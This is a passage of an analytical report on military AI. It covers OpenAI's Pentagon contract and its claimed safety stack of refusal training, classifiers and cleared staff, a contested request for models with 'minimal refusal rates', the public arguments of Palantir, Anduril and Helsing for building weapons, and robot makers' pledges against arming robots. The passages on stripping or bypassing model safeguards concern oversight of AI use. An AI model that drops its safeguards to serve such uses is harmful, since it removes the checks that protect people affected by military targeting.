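
The exclusion also may not cover Cyber Command, whose contract with OpenAI was active at the time. Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, but it has close ties to the NSA. Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to lead both.

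The amendment did not change the weapons clause.

### Can technical restrictions replace contract terms?

Mulligan argued mainly that the critics attached too much importance to wording. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Glover, she said people wrongly assumed that a single usage policy provision was all that prevented mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. She wrote that US law already prevents the worst outcomes and that OpenAI's technical controls "are often more reliable than contract clauses anyway".

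OpenAI describes three such protections:

- **Cloud-only deployment:** The Pentagon reaches the models through the cloud and cannot install them on computers in the field.
- **A company-run "safety stack":** OpenAI trains the models to refuse certain requests and runs classifiers on their use. It claims "full discretion" over these safeguards and can update them.
- **Cleared staff:** OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".

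Mulligan's argument is somewhat persuasive, because Anthropic had contractual limits but could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block any use. If OpenAI can check for itself whether the Pentagon is crossing a red line, as it claims, it has a safeguard Anthropic lacked. Shortly before the February deals, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that the companies would need both safe models and oversight of how the military used them.

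Cloud-only deployment protects less than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost contact with its base, but a drone with a working data link could, in principle, receive instructions from a model in the cloud. According to Glover, a source told The Verge that much of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, already runs in the cloud. The restriction does nothing to prevent mass surveillance, because analysts would process that much data in the cloud anyway.

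The classifiers and cleared staff could help with both problems, but OpenAI has not explained how they would monitor classified work across a department with more than two million service members. It is also unclear what would happen if a classifier blocked a use the Pentagon considered lawful. Altman told employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept. Under Trump's June memorandum, officials might also treat a stricter classifier as a modification that needs federal approval.

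The technical restrictions therefore support OpenAI's red lines only if the company keeps control of those restrictions. Contract records published in September raised some doubt about whether the Pentagon had been willing to let it do so.

### The contract records

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. They cover the July 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and later amendments. By September 2026, the only contract for classified networks that the government had released was OpenAI's, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

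Biddle reports that all four companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The possible uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Each contract also provided for the company and the military to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that this appeared to be the first time anyone had spelled out the extent of the collaboration.

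These companies were therefore doing more than selling the Pentagon a general-purpose product, so it is harder for any of them to disclaim responsibility for how the military uses the result. The records show that in 2025 Anthropic had agreed to much the same kind of work as its rivals. This is not evidence of hypocrisy, since Anthropic had openly supported most military uses.

The most disputed document is a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003. It calls for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that the company accepted an expanded version with the same number.

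OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the Pentagon had proposed it in an early draft and removed it when OpenAI objected (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's lawyer had at first contradicted this. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not final and that the correct one would follow. An honest mix-up between versions is possible. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the government's reversal does not depend on what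 the outlet says about OpenAI.

The Pentagon's request is awkward for OpenAI even if the company refused it. In the same LinkedIn post, Mulligan wrote that "the Department was not asking us to modify how our models behave", and that officials had told OpenAI it could refuse whatever it wanted. According to Evans, the Pentagon had asked for models that would refuse as little as possible. Perhaps Mulligan was describing only the final talks on the classified agreement, but she did not mention the earlier request in her post.

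A model with a low refusal rate could still have safeguards. Ordinary ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked for help prioritising drone strikes, and officers planning lawful strikes would need a model that refuses less often. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The contract that OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted the text, so outsiders cannot check what OpenAI agreed to on refusals.

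### Meta, xAI and the agreements of May 2026

Other AI companies opened their models to the military with less public explanation. In November 2024 Meta made its Llama models available to US defence agencies and their contractors, as an exception to its usage policy, which banned military uses. Users can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta cannot filter their requests the way OpenAI says it does. Meta would have to rely mainly on its licence terms to enforce any limit.

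xAI reached an agreement to put its Grok model on classified systems on 23 February 2026, while Anthropic was still negotiating. It accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful" standard and does not appear to have published any red lines of its own. The agreement gave the Pentagon another possible replacement for Claude before Hegseth's deadline expired.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced a larger group of agreements for its classified networks, naming seven companies in the morning and adding Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI), Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection, but not Meta. OpenAI and SpaceX had already supplied tools for military scenarios, and the new agreements extended the use of those tools to everyday operations, according to the Washington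 Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

The Pentagon wrote that the technology was for "lawful operational use" and mentioned no other limits. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven had accepted OpenAI's terms. That is probably wrong about Google, which reportedly promised to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it has full control over its own.

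OpenAI appears to be the only one of the eight companies to have published contract wording that limits military use. Reporters revealed Google's limits, and lawyers doubt that those limits are enforceable. The other six may have negotiated limits in private, but the Pentagon has not disclosed any. Some of them also have less obvious reason to set limits. Nvidia, for example, is mainly a chipmaker, and Reflection, an AI startup backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released a model by July.

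Warren wrote to Hegseth that month to ask for the full terms of all eight agreements. She cited a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, and asked whether any of the companies had received narrower language that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic. The March amendment suggests that OpenAI did, at least on purchased data.

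## Palantir and other defence contractors: public arguments for building AI weapons

Most of the companies that signed Pentagon agreements in May 2026 said little in public about why. Palantir, which helped bring Claude onto classified networks, has explained at length why it does military work. In April 2026 it published 22 points on politics and technology, arguing among other things that American engineers have a duty to help defend their country. Two younger weapons makers, Anduril in the United States and Helsing in Germany, also publish moral arguments for their work. All three describe themselves as defenders of democracy, but they disagree about who should decide which governments to arm.

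### The argument of the 22 points

Palantir posted the statement on X on Sunday 19 April. It consists of excerpts from *The Technological Republic*, a book by Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, the company's head of corporate affairs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* that the post had 32 million views within days. Many of the points are unrelated to weapons, but a few form a three-step argument.

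*The Technological Republic, in brief*, by Karp and Zamiska, begins by arguing that Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the country whose support allowed it to grow, and that its "engineering elite" must therefore take part in national defence. In the book, they point out that the government funded research behind rockets, satellites and medicines, and that the software industry grew out of the same partnership with government. They think the industry has since wasted its talent on dating apps and online shopping. UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025), a university's review of the book, quotes their complaint that technology companies build things "simply because they can".

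This history is a fair reason to think engineers owe the country something, but they could meet that obligation through taxes or by writing better software for hospitals. It also doesn't oblige them to do whatever the current government asks. Karp and Zamiska partly anticipate this objection, arguing that the country should give a Marine a better rifle on request, and that "the same goes for software", even while the public debates whether to send the Marine abroad at all. That reasoning works well for equipment that keeps a soldier alive, but less well for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because critics object to the weapon itself and not only to the war.

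Karp and Zamiska next claim that hard power "in this century will be built on software". DW's *Palantir* (2026) provides good evidence that software already matters a great deal, reporting that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, provided data for numerous airstrikes in the war with Iran. But Karp and Zamiska go further and predict that AI will replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence. Daniel Drezner, who writes on international relations, rejects this in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, arguing that even an AI arms race would not make the nuclear one obsolete. If he is right, the United States could fall behind in AI weapons for a while and still deter a major attack, so the case for urgency is weaker than Karp and Zamiska suggest.

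Finally, they argue that somebody will build AI weapons whatever Americans do, so the only questions left are "who will build them and for what purpose". They write that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates".

### What follows if AI weapons are inevitable

This is largely right as a prediction. "AI weapons" covers everything from a missile that steers itself to a drone that picks its own targets, and armies already have some of these. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) discusses a Russian drone whose AI chose its own target.

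No American company can therefore keep AI weapons out of the world by refusing to make them. A country whose enemies have such weapons also needs a way to defeat them, and somebody has to build it. If every good engineer in the United States refused, AI weapons would still exist and the American military would be worse off. This is a strong argument against a general boycott.

The argument that AI weapons are inevitable is much weaker against a refusal by one company. When Google left Project Maven, Palantir took the work on, so the Pentagon still got its software. An engineer who believes that somebody will always do the work can also conclude that she need not do it. To answer her, Karp and Zamiska have to return to their claim of a moral debt and say that everyone must do a share, because the inevitability of AI weapons does not create that duty.

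Even if AI weapons are inevitable, companies can still choose which ones to build. A military facing an enemy's drone swarm might want jammers, guns that shoot down drones, or a swarm of its own that hunts people, and a company could supply the first two and refuse the third. Amodei accepts most of Karp's premises, including that democracies need AI to defend themselves, but he won't supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons because he thinks it is too unreliable. That objection still applies if an enemy is willing to use unreliable weapons.

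People who accept the prediction often conclude that the weapons need rules. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) call the military's adoption of AI inevitable and demand a strong legal and ethical framework for it. The Help Net Security article also calls for international rules, despite the Russian drone. Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes. In 1995, states used the same convention to ban blinding laser weapons, although they were able to build them.

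Karp could reply that lasers were an easy case, since armies had little to gain from blinding people. Autonomy is more useful and much harder to inspect, because an army might be able to make a supervised drone autonomous with a software update. This is a serious problem for any treaty. But an adversary's plans also depend partly on what it expects the United States to do. If each side builds a weapon because it is certain that the other will, the prediction is partly self-fulfilling.

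Drezner thinks the "come on, everyone's doing it" argument sounds "awfully high-schoolish", and that Karp and Zamiska would do better to argue that AI greatly increases military power. They also undermine their own complaint about "theatrical debates", because if a country's purpose in building AI weapons matters, people need to debate it.

### "We have chosen sides": the 2020 stock market filing

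Palantir made much the same case to investors six years earlier. Its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), filed that August to list its shares on the New York Stock Exchange, opens with a letter from Karp. He wrote that the company's software "is used to target terrorists and to keep soldiers safe", and that anyone who sends people into danger has a duty to equip them. "We have chosen sides," he added, "and we know that our partners value our commitment."

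In the same letter, Karp objected to letting Silicon Valley's engineers decide how governments may use technology. He wrote that they may know more about software, but not "about how society should be organized or what justice requires". His company now publishes its own views on national service, religious belief and which cultures are "regressive", which is a little odd given that objection. He could answer that he is only joining a public debate, whereas a company that withholds its software is trying to get its way through means other than argument.

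Palantir's patriotic message came at a good time for its business. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palantir waves the flag and embraces its U.S. government roots* (2020) reported that the company had spent a decade trying to shed its image as a tool of the US government so that it could sell to businesses. By the time of the filing, its government work was growing rapidly. Fortune (2020) reported that Palantir had earned more from the US Army in the first half of that year than in the previous ten years combined.

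The filing also contains Palantir's clearest published refusals. The company said it generally does not do business with customers or governments whose actions it considers inconsistent with its mission "to support Western liberal democracy and its strategic allies". It also said it does not work with the Chinese Communist Party or host its software in China, and warned investors that this could limit its growth.

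Investors can sue over misleading statements in a filing like this, so Palantir had more reason to be careful there than in a post on X. But refusing to work with the Chinese Communist Party probably lost it little business, because American intelligence agencies would have been unlikely to keep a supplier that also worked for Beijing. The phrase "strategic allies" could include allies that are not democracies. These commitments also rule out certain customers without restricting how the others use Palantir's products. In the 22 points, Karp and Zamiska set no limit on autonomy and do not ask for a person to approve each attack.

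Palantir also had a commercial reason to resist activists. It warned investors that seeming to yield to them could damage its relationships with governments. Google later had some of this trouble when Pentagon officials who remembered its withdrawal from Maven became wary of relying on it.

Karp has continued the practice in his letters to investors. One annual letter ended with a passage from the political scientist Samuel Huntington on the rise of the West. At about the same time, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that "we are at war with China". The company was reporting record revenues, according to The Stack's *Palantir CEO signs off year with nod to West's organised violence*.

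### Anduril: letting the government choose

Anduril makes drones and other autonomous systems. Its co-founder Trae Stephens published the essay *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* in 2022, and the company's mission document has the same title. Another founder, Palmer Luckey, defends AI weapons on moral grounds by citing their accuracy. He argues that anyone who has to kill should minimise harm to bystanders, so "there's no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if that technology lets people say that a robot never decides who dies. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* reproduces the remark.

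If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than a human with an older weapon, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. Amodei objects that today's models are not good enough to do this, so he and Luckey disagree mainly about the facts, and testing could narrow their disagreement. Other critics believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Luckey's argument doesn't rebut that principle, but it raises the question of how many deaths these critics would accept to keep it.

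Luckey told the New York Post in March 2026, during the Anthropic dispute, that he would sell to whomever the US government allowed. He said that anyone who wants a defence company to go "beyond the law" in choosing its customers wants a "corporatocracy" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). Luckey also said that Google's withdrawal from Maven would have led to a world in which technology executives had more power over foreign policy than the president.

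That is an exaggeration. When Google withdrew its own labour, the Pentagon found another supplier. A company that refuses has real power over the government only when nobody can replace it, which was nearly Anthropic's position in February 2026. By Luckey's standard, Palantir would also be guilty, because in 2020 it ruled out customers based on its own mission.

Luckey's rule led Anduril into an awkward partnership in November 2025, when it announced a joint venture on autonomous weapons with EDGE Group, a conglomerate controlled by the United Arab Emirates. The UAE agreed to buy the first 50 of the venture's Omen drones. The Intercept's *Anduril Partners With UAE Bomb Maker Accused of Arming Sudan's Genocide* (2025) counts 14 references to democracy in Anduril's mission document and notes that Freedom House gave the UAE 18 out of 100 for political freedom. A France 24 investigation found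 that an EDGE subsidiary had supplied mortar rounds that reached the Rapid Support Forces, the militia accused of genocide in Sudan. The UAE denies arming the group.

The two companies promised to comply with American and Emirati law, so the deal fits Luckey's rule about obeying the government, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of an arsenal of democracy. Anduril might say that the UAE is a useful ally of democracies, but that would justify selling to almost any friendly autocrat. In practice, Anduril seems to use "democracy" to describe the side it is on, not to limit whom it will supply.

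Luckey's appeal to the people's elected leaders is also weaker now that he advises them. Even if his advice is honest, he can no longer say that the government simply decides and his company follows. In autumn 2026 he and Elon Musk took on roles in Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of automated and AI-powered weapons. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reports that Anduril could benefit from the study's recommendations. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) accuses Hegseth of inviting conflicts of interest.

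### Helsing: choosing its own democracies

Helsing, which makes strike drones and military software, started in Munich in 2021 with the slogan "Artificial intelligence to protect democracies". It chooses for itself which democracies to work with, using what its *Dedication To Mission* calls "quantitative and qualitative guidelines". According to Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, Helsing began with the Economist's Democracy Index but found that a score did not capture grey areas, such as how a country behaves in war. Staff discuss such cases in ethics workshops, and its three founders make the final decision.

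This commitment is stricter than Anduril's, since Helsing could turn down a sale that the law allows. But Helsing's ethics statement lists no country that the company has turned down, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever refused a sale because of the guidelines.

Helsing also argues, much as Karp does, that open societies, if they care about ethics, "cannot leave the development of advanced defence technologies to third parties". On this view, engineers with scruples are the people who should be building weapons. That is persuasive only if they can act on their scruples at the company, and Helsing says that all its staff can challenge decisions about technology and customers.

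Helsing's position on autonomy is more specific than anything in Palantir's 22 points. *HX-2*, the product page for its strike drone, commits the company to having a human "in or on the loop for all critical decisions". The words "or on" allow weapons that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classes as autonomous. Antoine Bordes of Helsing told students at École Polytechnique that the decision to open fire "must remain in human hands". That standard is stricter, because a person who fails to press a stop button has arguably not made the decision to fire.

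Helsing is unusually frank about the weakness of human supervision. It says that how well a person checks an AI depends on fatigue, mental workload, screen design and how reliable the AI seems, and it presents these as engineering problems that it works on every day. In November 2026 it launched Clarity, a platform that organises battlefield information for an operator to review. Customers control the platform's data and operations, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets*. This protects a country's independence, but it probably also prevents Helsing from checking how carefully operators review the information.

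Germany, one of those customers, has been loosening its own standard. In 2020 its government told parliament that a human must decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon. Eckert (2026) reports in *Autonome Waffen* that the armed forces' new AI policy distinguishes human control from human interaction. The defence ministry still maintains that humans decide on the use of force, but it gave two examples of what a weapon might do without further human involvement: a ship's defences shooting at incoming missiles, drones or attack boats, and suppressive fire on enemy positions to rescue stranded soldiers. The suppressive fire is much more contentious because there are people in those positions. Helsing's "on the loop" rule might permit it if someone were watching.

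### Why Palantir published its views

Palantir introduced the 22 points by saying it gets "asked a lot", but people had been asking for years, so this does not explain why the company answered in April 2026. Karp and Zamiska's book had been out for about a year, and in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) took the post for an anniversary celebration. Because the text came from the book, the events of 2026 could have influenced only which excerpts Palantir chose and when it posted them.

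Karp may simply believe the argument. He has a doctorate in social theory and has been making the same case about soldiers, software and Silicon Valley since at least 2020. Several of the points are also bad salesmanship. Proposing that everyone share the risk of war does not help sell software, and a company with European police forces among its customers gains little by lecturing Germany about its "postwar neutering". In response, the political scientist Cas Mudde urged Europe to divest from Palantir. At the time, the company's contract with the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia was due to expire in October, and the state had invited competing bids. But the central claim also serves Palantir's interests, since the company profits if governments decide that power depends on software.

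Karpf reads the whole thing as a sales pitch by a company that wants to be the leading weapons manufacturer of the next century. He notes that it appeared soon after the government had punished Anthropic, and that Palantir's shares were trading at more than 230 times its earnings, which implies that investors expected enormous growth. Earlier in April, Trump had praised Palantir's "great war fighting capabilities" in a post that included its stock ticker. The shares rose afterwards, according to Techdirt's *Palantir Goes Mask-Off For Fascism. It Won't End Well* (2026). On this reading, Palantir was showing the administration that it would be a more loyal supplier than Anthropic.

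The timing fits this explanation, though it would also fit an anniversary. Stronger evidence came on 30 June, when Palantir posted nine more points, this time on "AI sovereignty". They urged institutions to keep their data and control the weights of their models, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto takes aim at the labs*, points out that this advice favours Palantir over AI companies that charge by usage. The second statement is much closer to an advertisement than the first. Palantir's close identification with Trump is also a commercial risk, because a later government may hold it against the company, and Drezner doubts that Palantir will gain from it.

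The book may have been written for employees. Karpf calls it "little more than a recruitment brochure" and describes a five-chapter section about how good it is to work at Palantir. The first of the 22 points is addressed to engineers, and Palantir had told investors in 2020 that public criticism could make it harder to hire and keep staff. In 2025 it ran a fellowship that included a four-week seminar on Western civilisation and whether it was worth defending, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Wikipedia. Helsing says that ethics comes up in nearly every job interview. A weapons company needs to be able to answer questions about ethics, and a published philosophy also helps it attract people who already agree.

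Palantir may need to give its current employees the same answer. Thirteen former employees criticised its work for the Trump administration in an open letter in 2025. That year US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the company a $30 million contract, without competitive bidding, for a system that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. In February 2026 the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) asked the board to commission an independent review of the company's work for ICE and the Department of Homeland Security. Scrutiny in Congress was also growing.

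Palantir was being "asked a lot" in April, and many of the questions were about immigration. If the 22 points were meant as a reply, they were evasive. Karp and Zamiska defend military work directly and say Silicon Valley must help fight violent crime, but they never mention ICE, deportation or what the company's software does with people's data.

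## Joint pledges by robot makers and AI researchers against weapons

When one company refuses weapons work, a rival may take it, as Palantir did when it took over Google's part of Project Maven. A joint pledge could in principle solve this problem, because if every company able to do the work refuses it, none loses business to the others. AI researchers and robot makers issued joint pledges in 2018 and 2022, after a small Canadian company made a similar promise by itself in 2014. However, few of the signatories would otherwise have competed to build weapons, and none of the pledges included a penalty for breaking it. Armed robots made by one signatory, Unitree, have since appeared in Chinese military exercises.

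### Clearpath Robotics in 2014

Clearpath Robotics, a maker of unmanned vehicles in Kitchener, Ontario, that then had 56 employees, promised in August 2014 not to "manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". Stop Killer Robots, the campaign group that published the statement in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014), believed that no company had made such a promise before. Ryan Gariepy, Clearpath's co-founder and chief technical officer, who drafted the statement, defined a killer robot as a system that takes potentially lethal action without a human making the final decision. By that definition, a weapon that fires unless an operator stops it would probably be a killer robot.

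Gariepy conceded that a computer might make fewer rash decisions under fire than a frightened soldier. But he thought a robot would never disobey an inhumane order, and that for the foreseeable future it could not judge whether a target was legitimate or an attack proportionate. He also expected people who had such weapons to value human life less. Better technology might resolve the objection about targets, as it might resolve Amodei's objection that today's models are unreliable, but it would not resolve the concern about valuing human life, since an army might find it even easier to use a weapon that works well.

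Clearpath kept its military customers, including the US and Canadian defence departments, and planned to continue supplying them with autonomous systems, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. The company wrote that it had "more to lose than others might", which is plausible because its existing customers were the most likely buyers of armed robots. But it did not name any contract it had turned down. According to The New Atlantis (2015), Clearpath had about 80 employees when Gariepy spoke at a UN meeting the following year, and its clients still included "various militaries worldwide".

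Clearpath also wanted other companies to follow its example. In 2017, Gariepy was the first of 116 company founders to sign a letter urging the UN to ban lethal autonomous weapons, according to Clearpath Robotics (2017). The company later signed both joint pledges, so it held the same public position for at least eight years.

### The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge of 2018

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, announced its pledge on 18 July 2018, six weeks after Google published its AI principles. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, production, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons, by which they meant fully autonomous ones. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the day of the announcement, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018).

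The signatories argued on moral grounds that machines should not make decisions to kill for which nobody would be culpable. Their practical concern was that a single group could start an arms race that the world has no means of managing. A joint pledge suits this second concern because rivals can solve the problem of an arms race only together. But the rivals here are mainly governments and their weapons suppliers, which did not sign. The signatories recognised this, so they called for international laws and offered their own pledge as a standard to keep until such laws existed.

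Most signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* gave up little by signing. Google DeepMind and Clearpath signed, but so did a firm of architects and the Sisters of St. Francis, a religious order that nobody would have asked for a weapon. The organisations listed do not include Google itself, Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir or the large American arms manufacturers. The signatories set up no body to check whether they were keeping the promise, and no procedure for removing a name.

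The pledge eventually mattered for a few signatories. There is no public evidence that Gemini controls a weapon, so Google DeepMind has not clearly broken its promise. But Google gave up any veto over how the Pentagon uses its AI in April 2026, so the lab can no longer be sure it is not supporting autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis, who has defended Google's military work, also signed as an individual.

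Elon Musk's position is harder to reconcile with his signature on the pledge, because xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful" standard and he joined Project Meridian, the Pentagon's weapons study. Musk could say that the study also covers weapons that let a human decide whether to kill. If it recommends weapons that kill without a human decision, he will have helped develop the kind of weapon he promised to stay away from.

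Jeff Dean's signature had the most visible effect. It gave Alex Turner and his colleagues a reason to turn to him when they tried to keep Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. Google accepted the terms anyway, and Dean has since left to found a company.

### The 2022 letter on general-purpose robots

On 6 October 2022 six robotics organisations promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", such as robot dogs, and not to help others do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the robot dog Spot, led the effort. The signers had spent much of the previous year discussing the subject, according to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022).

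This promise was broader than those of 2014 and 2018 in that it covered any weapon on such a robot, including a gun that a soldier fires by remote control, but it applied to only one kind of product. The signers added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Read literally, this exempts missiles and armed drones but does not let an army put a rifle on a robot dog. Still, the signers were plainly thinking more about private individuals than about armies. They wrote of "untrustworthy people" and of a small number who had publicised their "makeshift efforts" to arm robots bought on the open market.

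The robot makers' stated reasons were partly commercial. Their letter warned of the risk of harm, and also that armed robots would damage public trust in the technology. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said that for society to accept these robots, "the public needs to know they can trust it". The letter and his statement both appear in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). Boston Dynamics had some experience of this problem. It had once received US military funding, and the New York police had cancelled a lease on one of its robots (Fortune, 2022).

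This concern explains why competitors would sign together. Most people cannot tell one company's robot dog from another's, so a video of any robot dog firing a rifle could make customers nervous about all of them. Every maker that hopes to sell to factories and homes therefore benefits if the others keep their robots unarmed. A maker that sells mainly to armies has much less to lose from such a video, which may even help its sales.

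The signers had few means of enforcement. They promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to "explore" technical features that might reduce the risk. Such features would be hard to design, since a robot built to carry equipment may be unable to tell a rifle from a camera of the same weight. The firmest measure was in Boston Dynamics' terms of sale, which ban customers from using its robots as weapons, or to harm or intimidate any person or animal. The company still works with police forces and militaries on tasks such as inspecting unexploded bombs. A customer who armed a Spot robot would breach the contract, but the terms bind only people who have agreed to them. Military Times (2022) doubted that anyone would heed the letter.

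### Armed robots made by Unitree

Unitree had already faced the problem of resale when it signed the pledge. In August 2022 a Russian news agency showed a robot dog closely resembling Unitree's Go1 at an arms fair in Moscow, with a rocket launcher on its back. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, the company replied that its products were for civilians only and that it could not trace the robot, and it blamed resellers. Two months later it promised to review its customers' intentions "when possible", though it already knew that this was often impossible.

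Several armed forces have used Unitree's robots since then. In autumn 2023 US Marines mounted a rocket launcher on a Go1 and fired it remotely. A British security company bought Unitree dogs for $3,500 each, modified them and supplied them to Ukraine's army, according to a Forbes report cited in the encyclopedia article *Unitree Robotics*. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a Unitree robot firing a rifle during a joint exercise with Cambodia. A soldier called it "a new team member" for urban combat, according to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald. In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video of an armed Go2, entitled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come".

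In 2024 Unitree denied having "any contractual or business relationship with any military-related parties", and in August 2025 it said that third parties had made all the military modifications to its robots. This may be true, since nobody outside has established how the Chinese military got them. Even the US Army has bought through middlemen, setting aside more than $60,000 since 2023 for four Unitree robot dogs from the company's American distributors, according to The Wire China.

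Unitree's sales to universities are harder to excuse. Kharon, a firm that investigates companies' links to sanctioned organisations, examined Chinese procurement records and found at least eight university customers with licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Two months earlier, Unitree had promised to review customers' intended applications. It may not have seen the documents, but a careful review would have included asking a university known for weapons research how it planned to use the robots.

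Charles Sun, a policy analyst, thinks Unitree "isn't really lying" about its civilian purpose. In *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, Sun (2026) explains that the Chinese state does not need to order a robot maker to work for the military. It gives promising companies tax breaks and cheap finance, and it encourages the universities that buy their products to do defence research. Unitree received tax benefits worth about $10.6 million in the first nine months of 2025. That November, a government ministry appointed its founder, Wang Xingxing, vice chair of a committee on robot standards, where he sits alongside representatives of a defence conglomerate. A company in this position can keep its promise not to arm robots and still end up supplying them to people who add weapons.

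Sun's account makes Unitree look more passive than it may have been. Martina reported for Reuters that Wang's 2016 master's thesis listed defence first among the possible applications of his work. He wrote it six years before the letter and may have changed his mind since, or may only have been listing possibilities, but the military's interest cannot have surprised him. Outsiders will struggle to learn more from the company, because in March 2025 China restricted what people may publish about its military. A RAND Corporation researcher told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots.

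These reports suggest that Unitree made little effort to find out what some of its customers wanted, but none shows that Unitree itself mounted a weapon on a robot. In 2026 it still called its products civilian, and its 364-page share prospectus did not mention the military. In June the Pentagon added Unitree to a list of 188 companies that it says support China's military, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026). An armed version of Unitree's AS2-W robot then appeared in joint drills in Mongolia, according to *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026).

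The record does not seem to have deterred investors. Unitree was worth about $9 billion just before its stock market debut in August. The Pentagon's listing limits Unitree's future sales to the US military, but the company was listed because of its place in China's defence industry, not because of a broken promise.

### The companies that did not sign

Ghost Robotics, the American company with perhaps the most to gain from selling robot dogs to armies, did not sign the 2022 letter. It has delivered about 1,000 Vision 60 robots, mostly to armed forces and government agencies that use them for surveillance and searches, and its first customer was the command that oversees the Navy SEALs, as Martina reported. Arms manufacturers have fitted guns to its machines. Jiren Parikh, who ran the company at the time of the letter, told TechCrunch that it was "not going to dictate to our government customers"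 how they used the robots, but he did limit sales to the United States and its allies. Like Palmer Luckey of Anduril, he was willing to restrict who could buy his products but not how buyers used them.

Chinese arms makers did not join either. A subsidiary of a large state-owned defence group makes the "Robot Wolf", which can carry grenade launchers and small missiles. State television reported in March 2026 that the robot could identify and aim at targets by itself, with a human deciding only whether to fire. Kharon linked its maker to Unitree, but only through a third company that has agreements with both, which is weak evidence that Unitree contributed to the weapon. In February 2026, another state-linked Chinese firm showed an export-ready robot dog with four anti-tank missiles at an arms fair in Riyadh, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank.

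These companies had no reason to join a pledge whose main commercial benefit was the trust of civilian customers. Without them, the signers could not keep armed robots from any army. An army could still buy one from a non-signer, or buy an unarmed robot from a dealer and attach a weapon.

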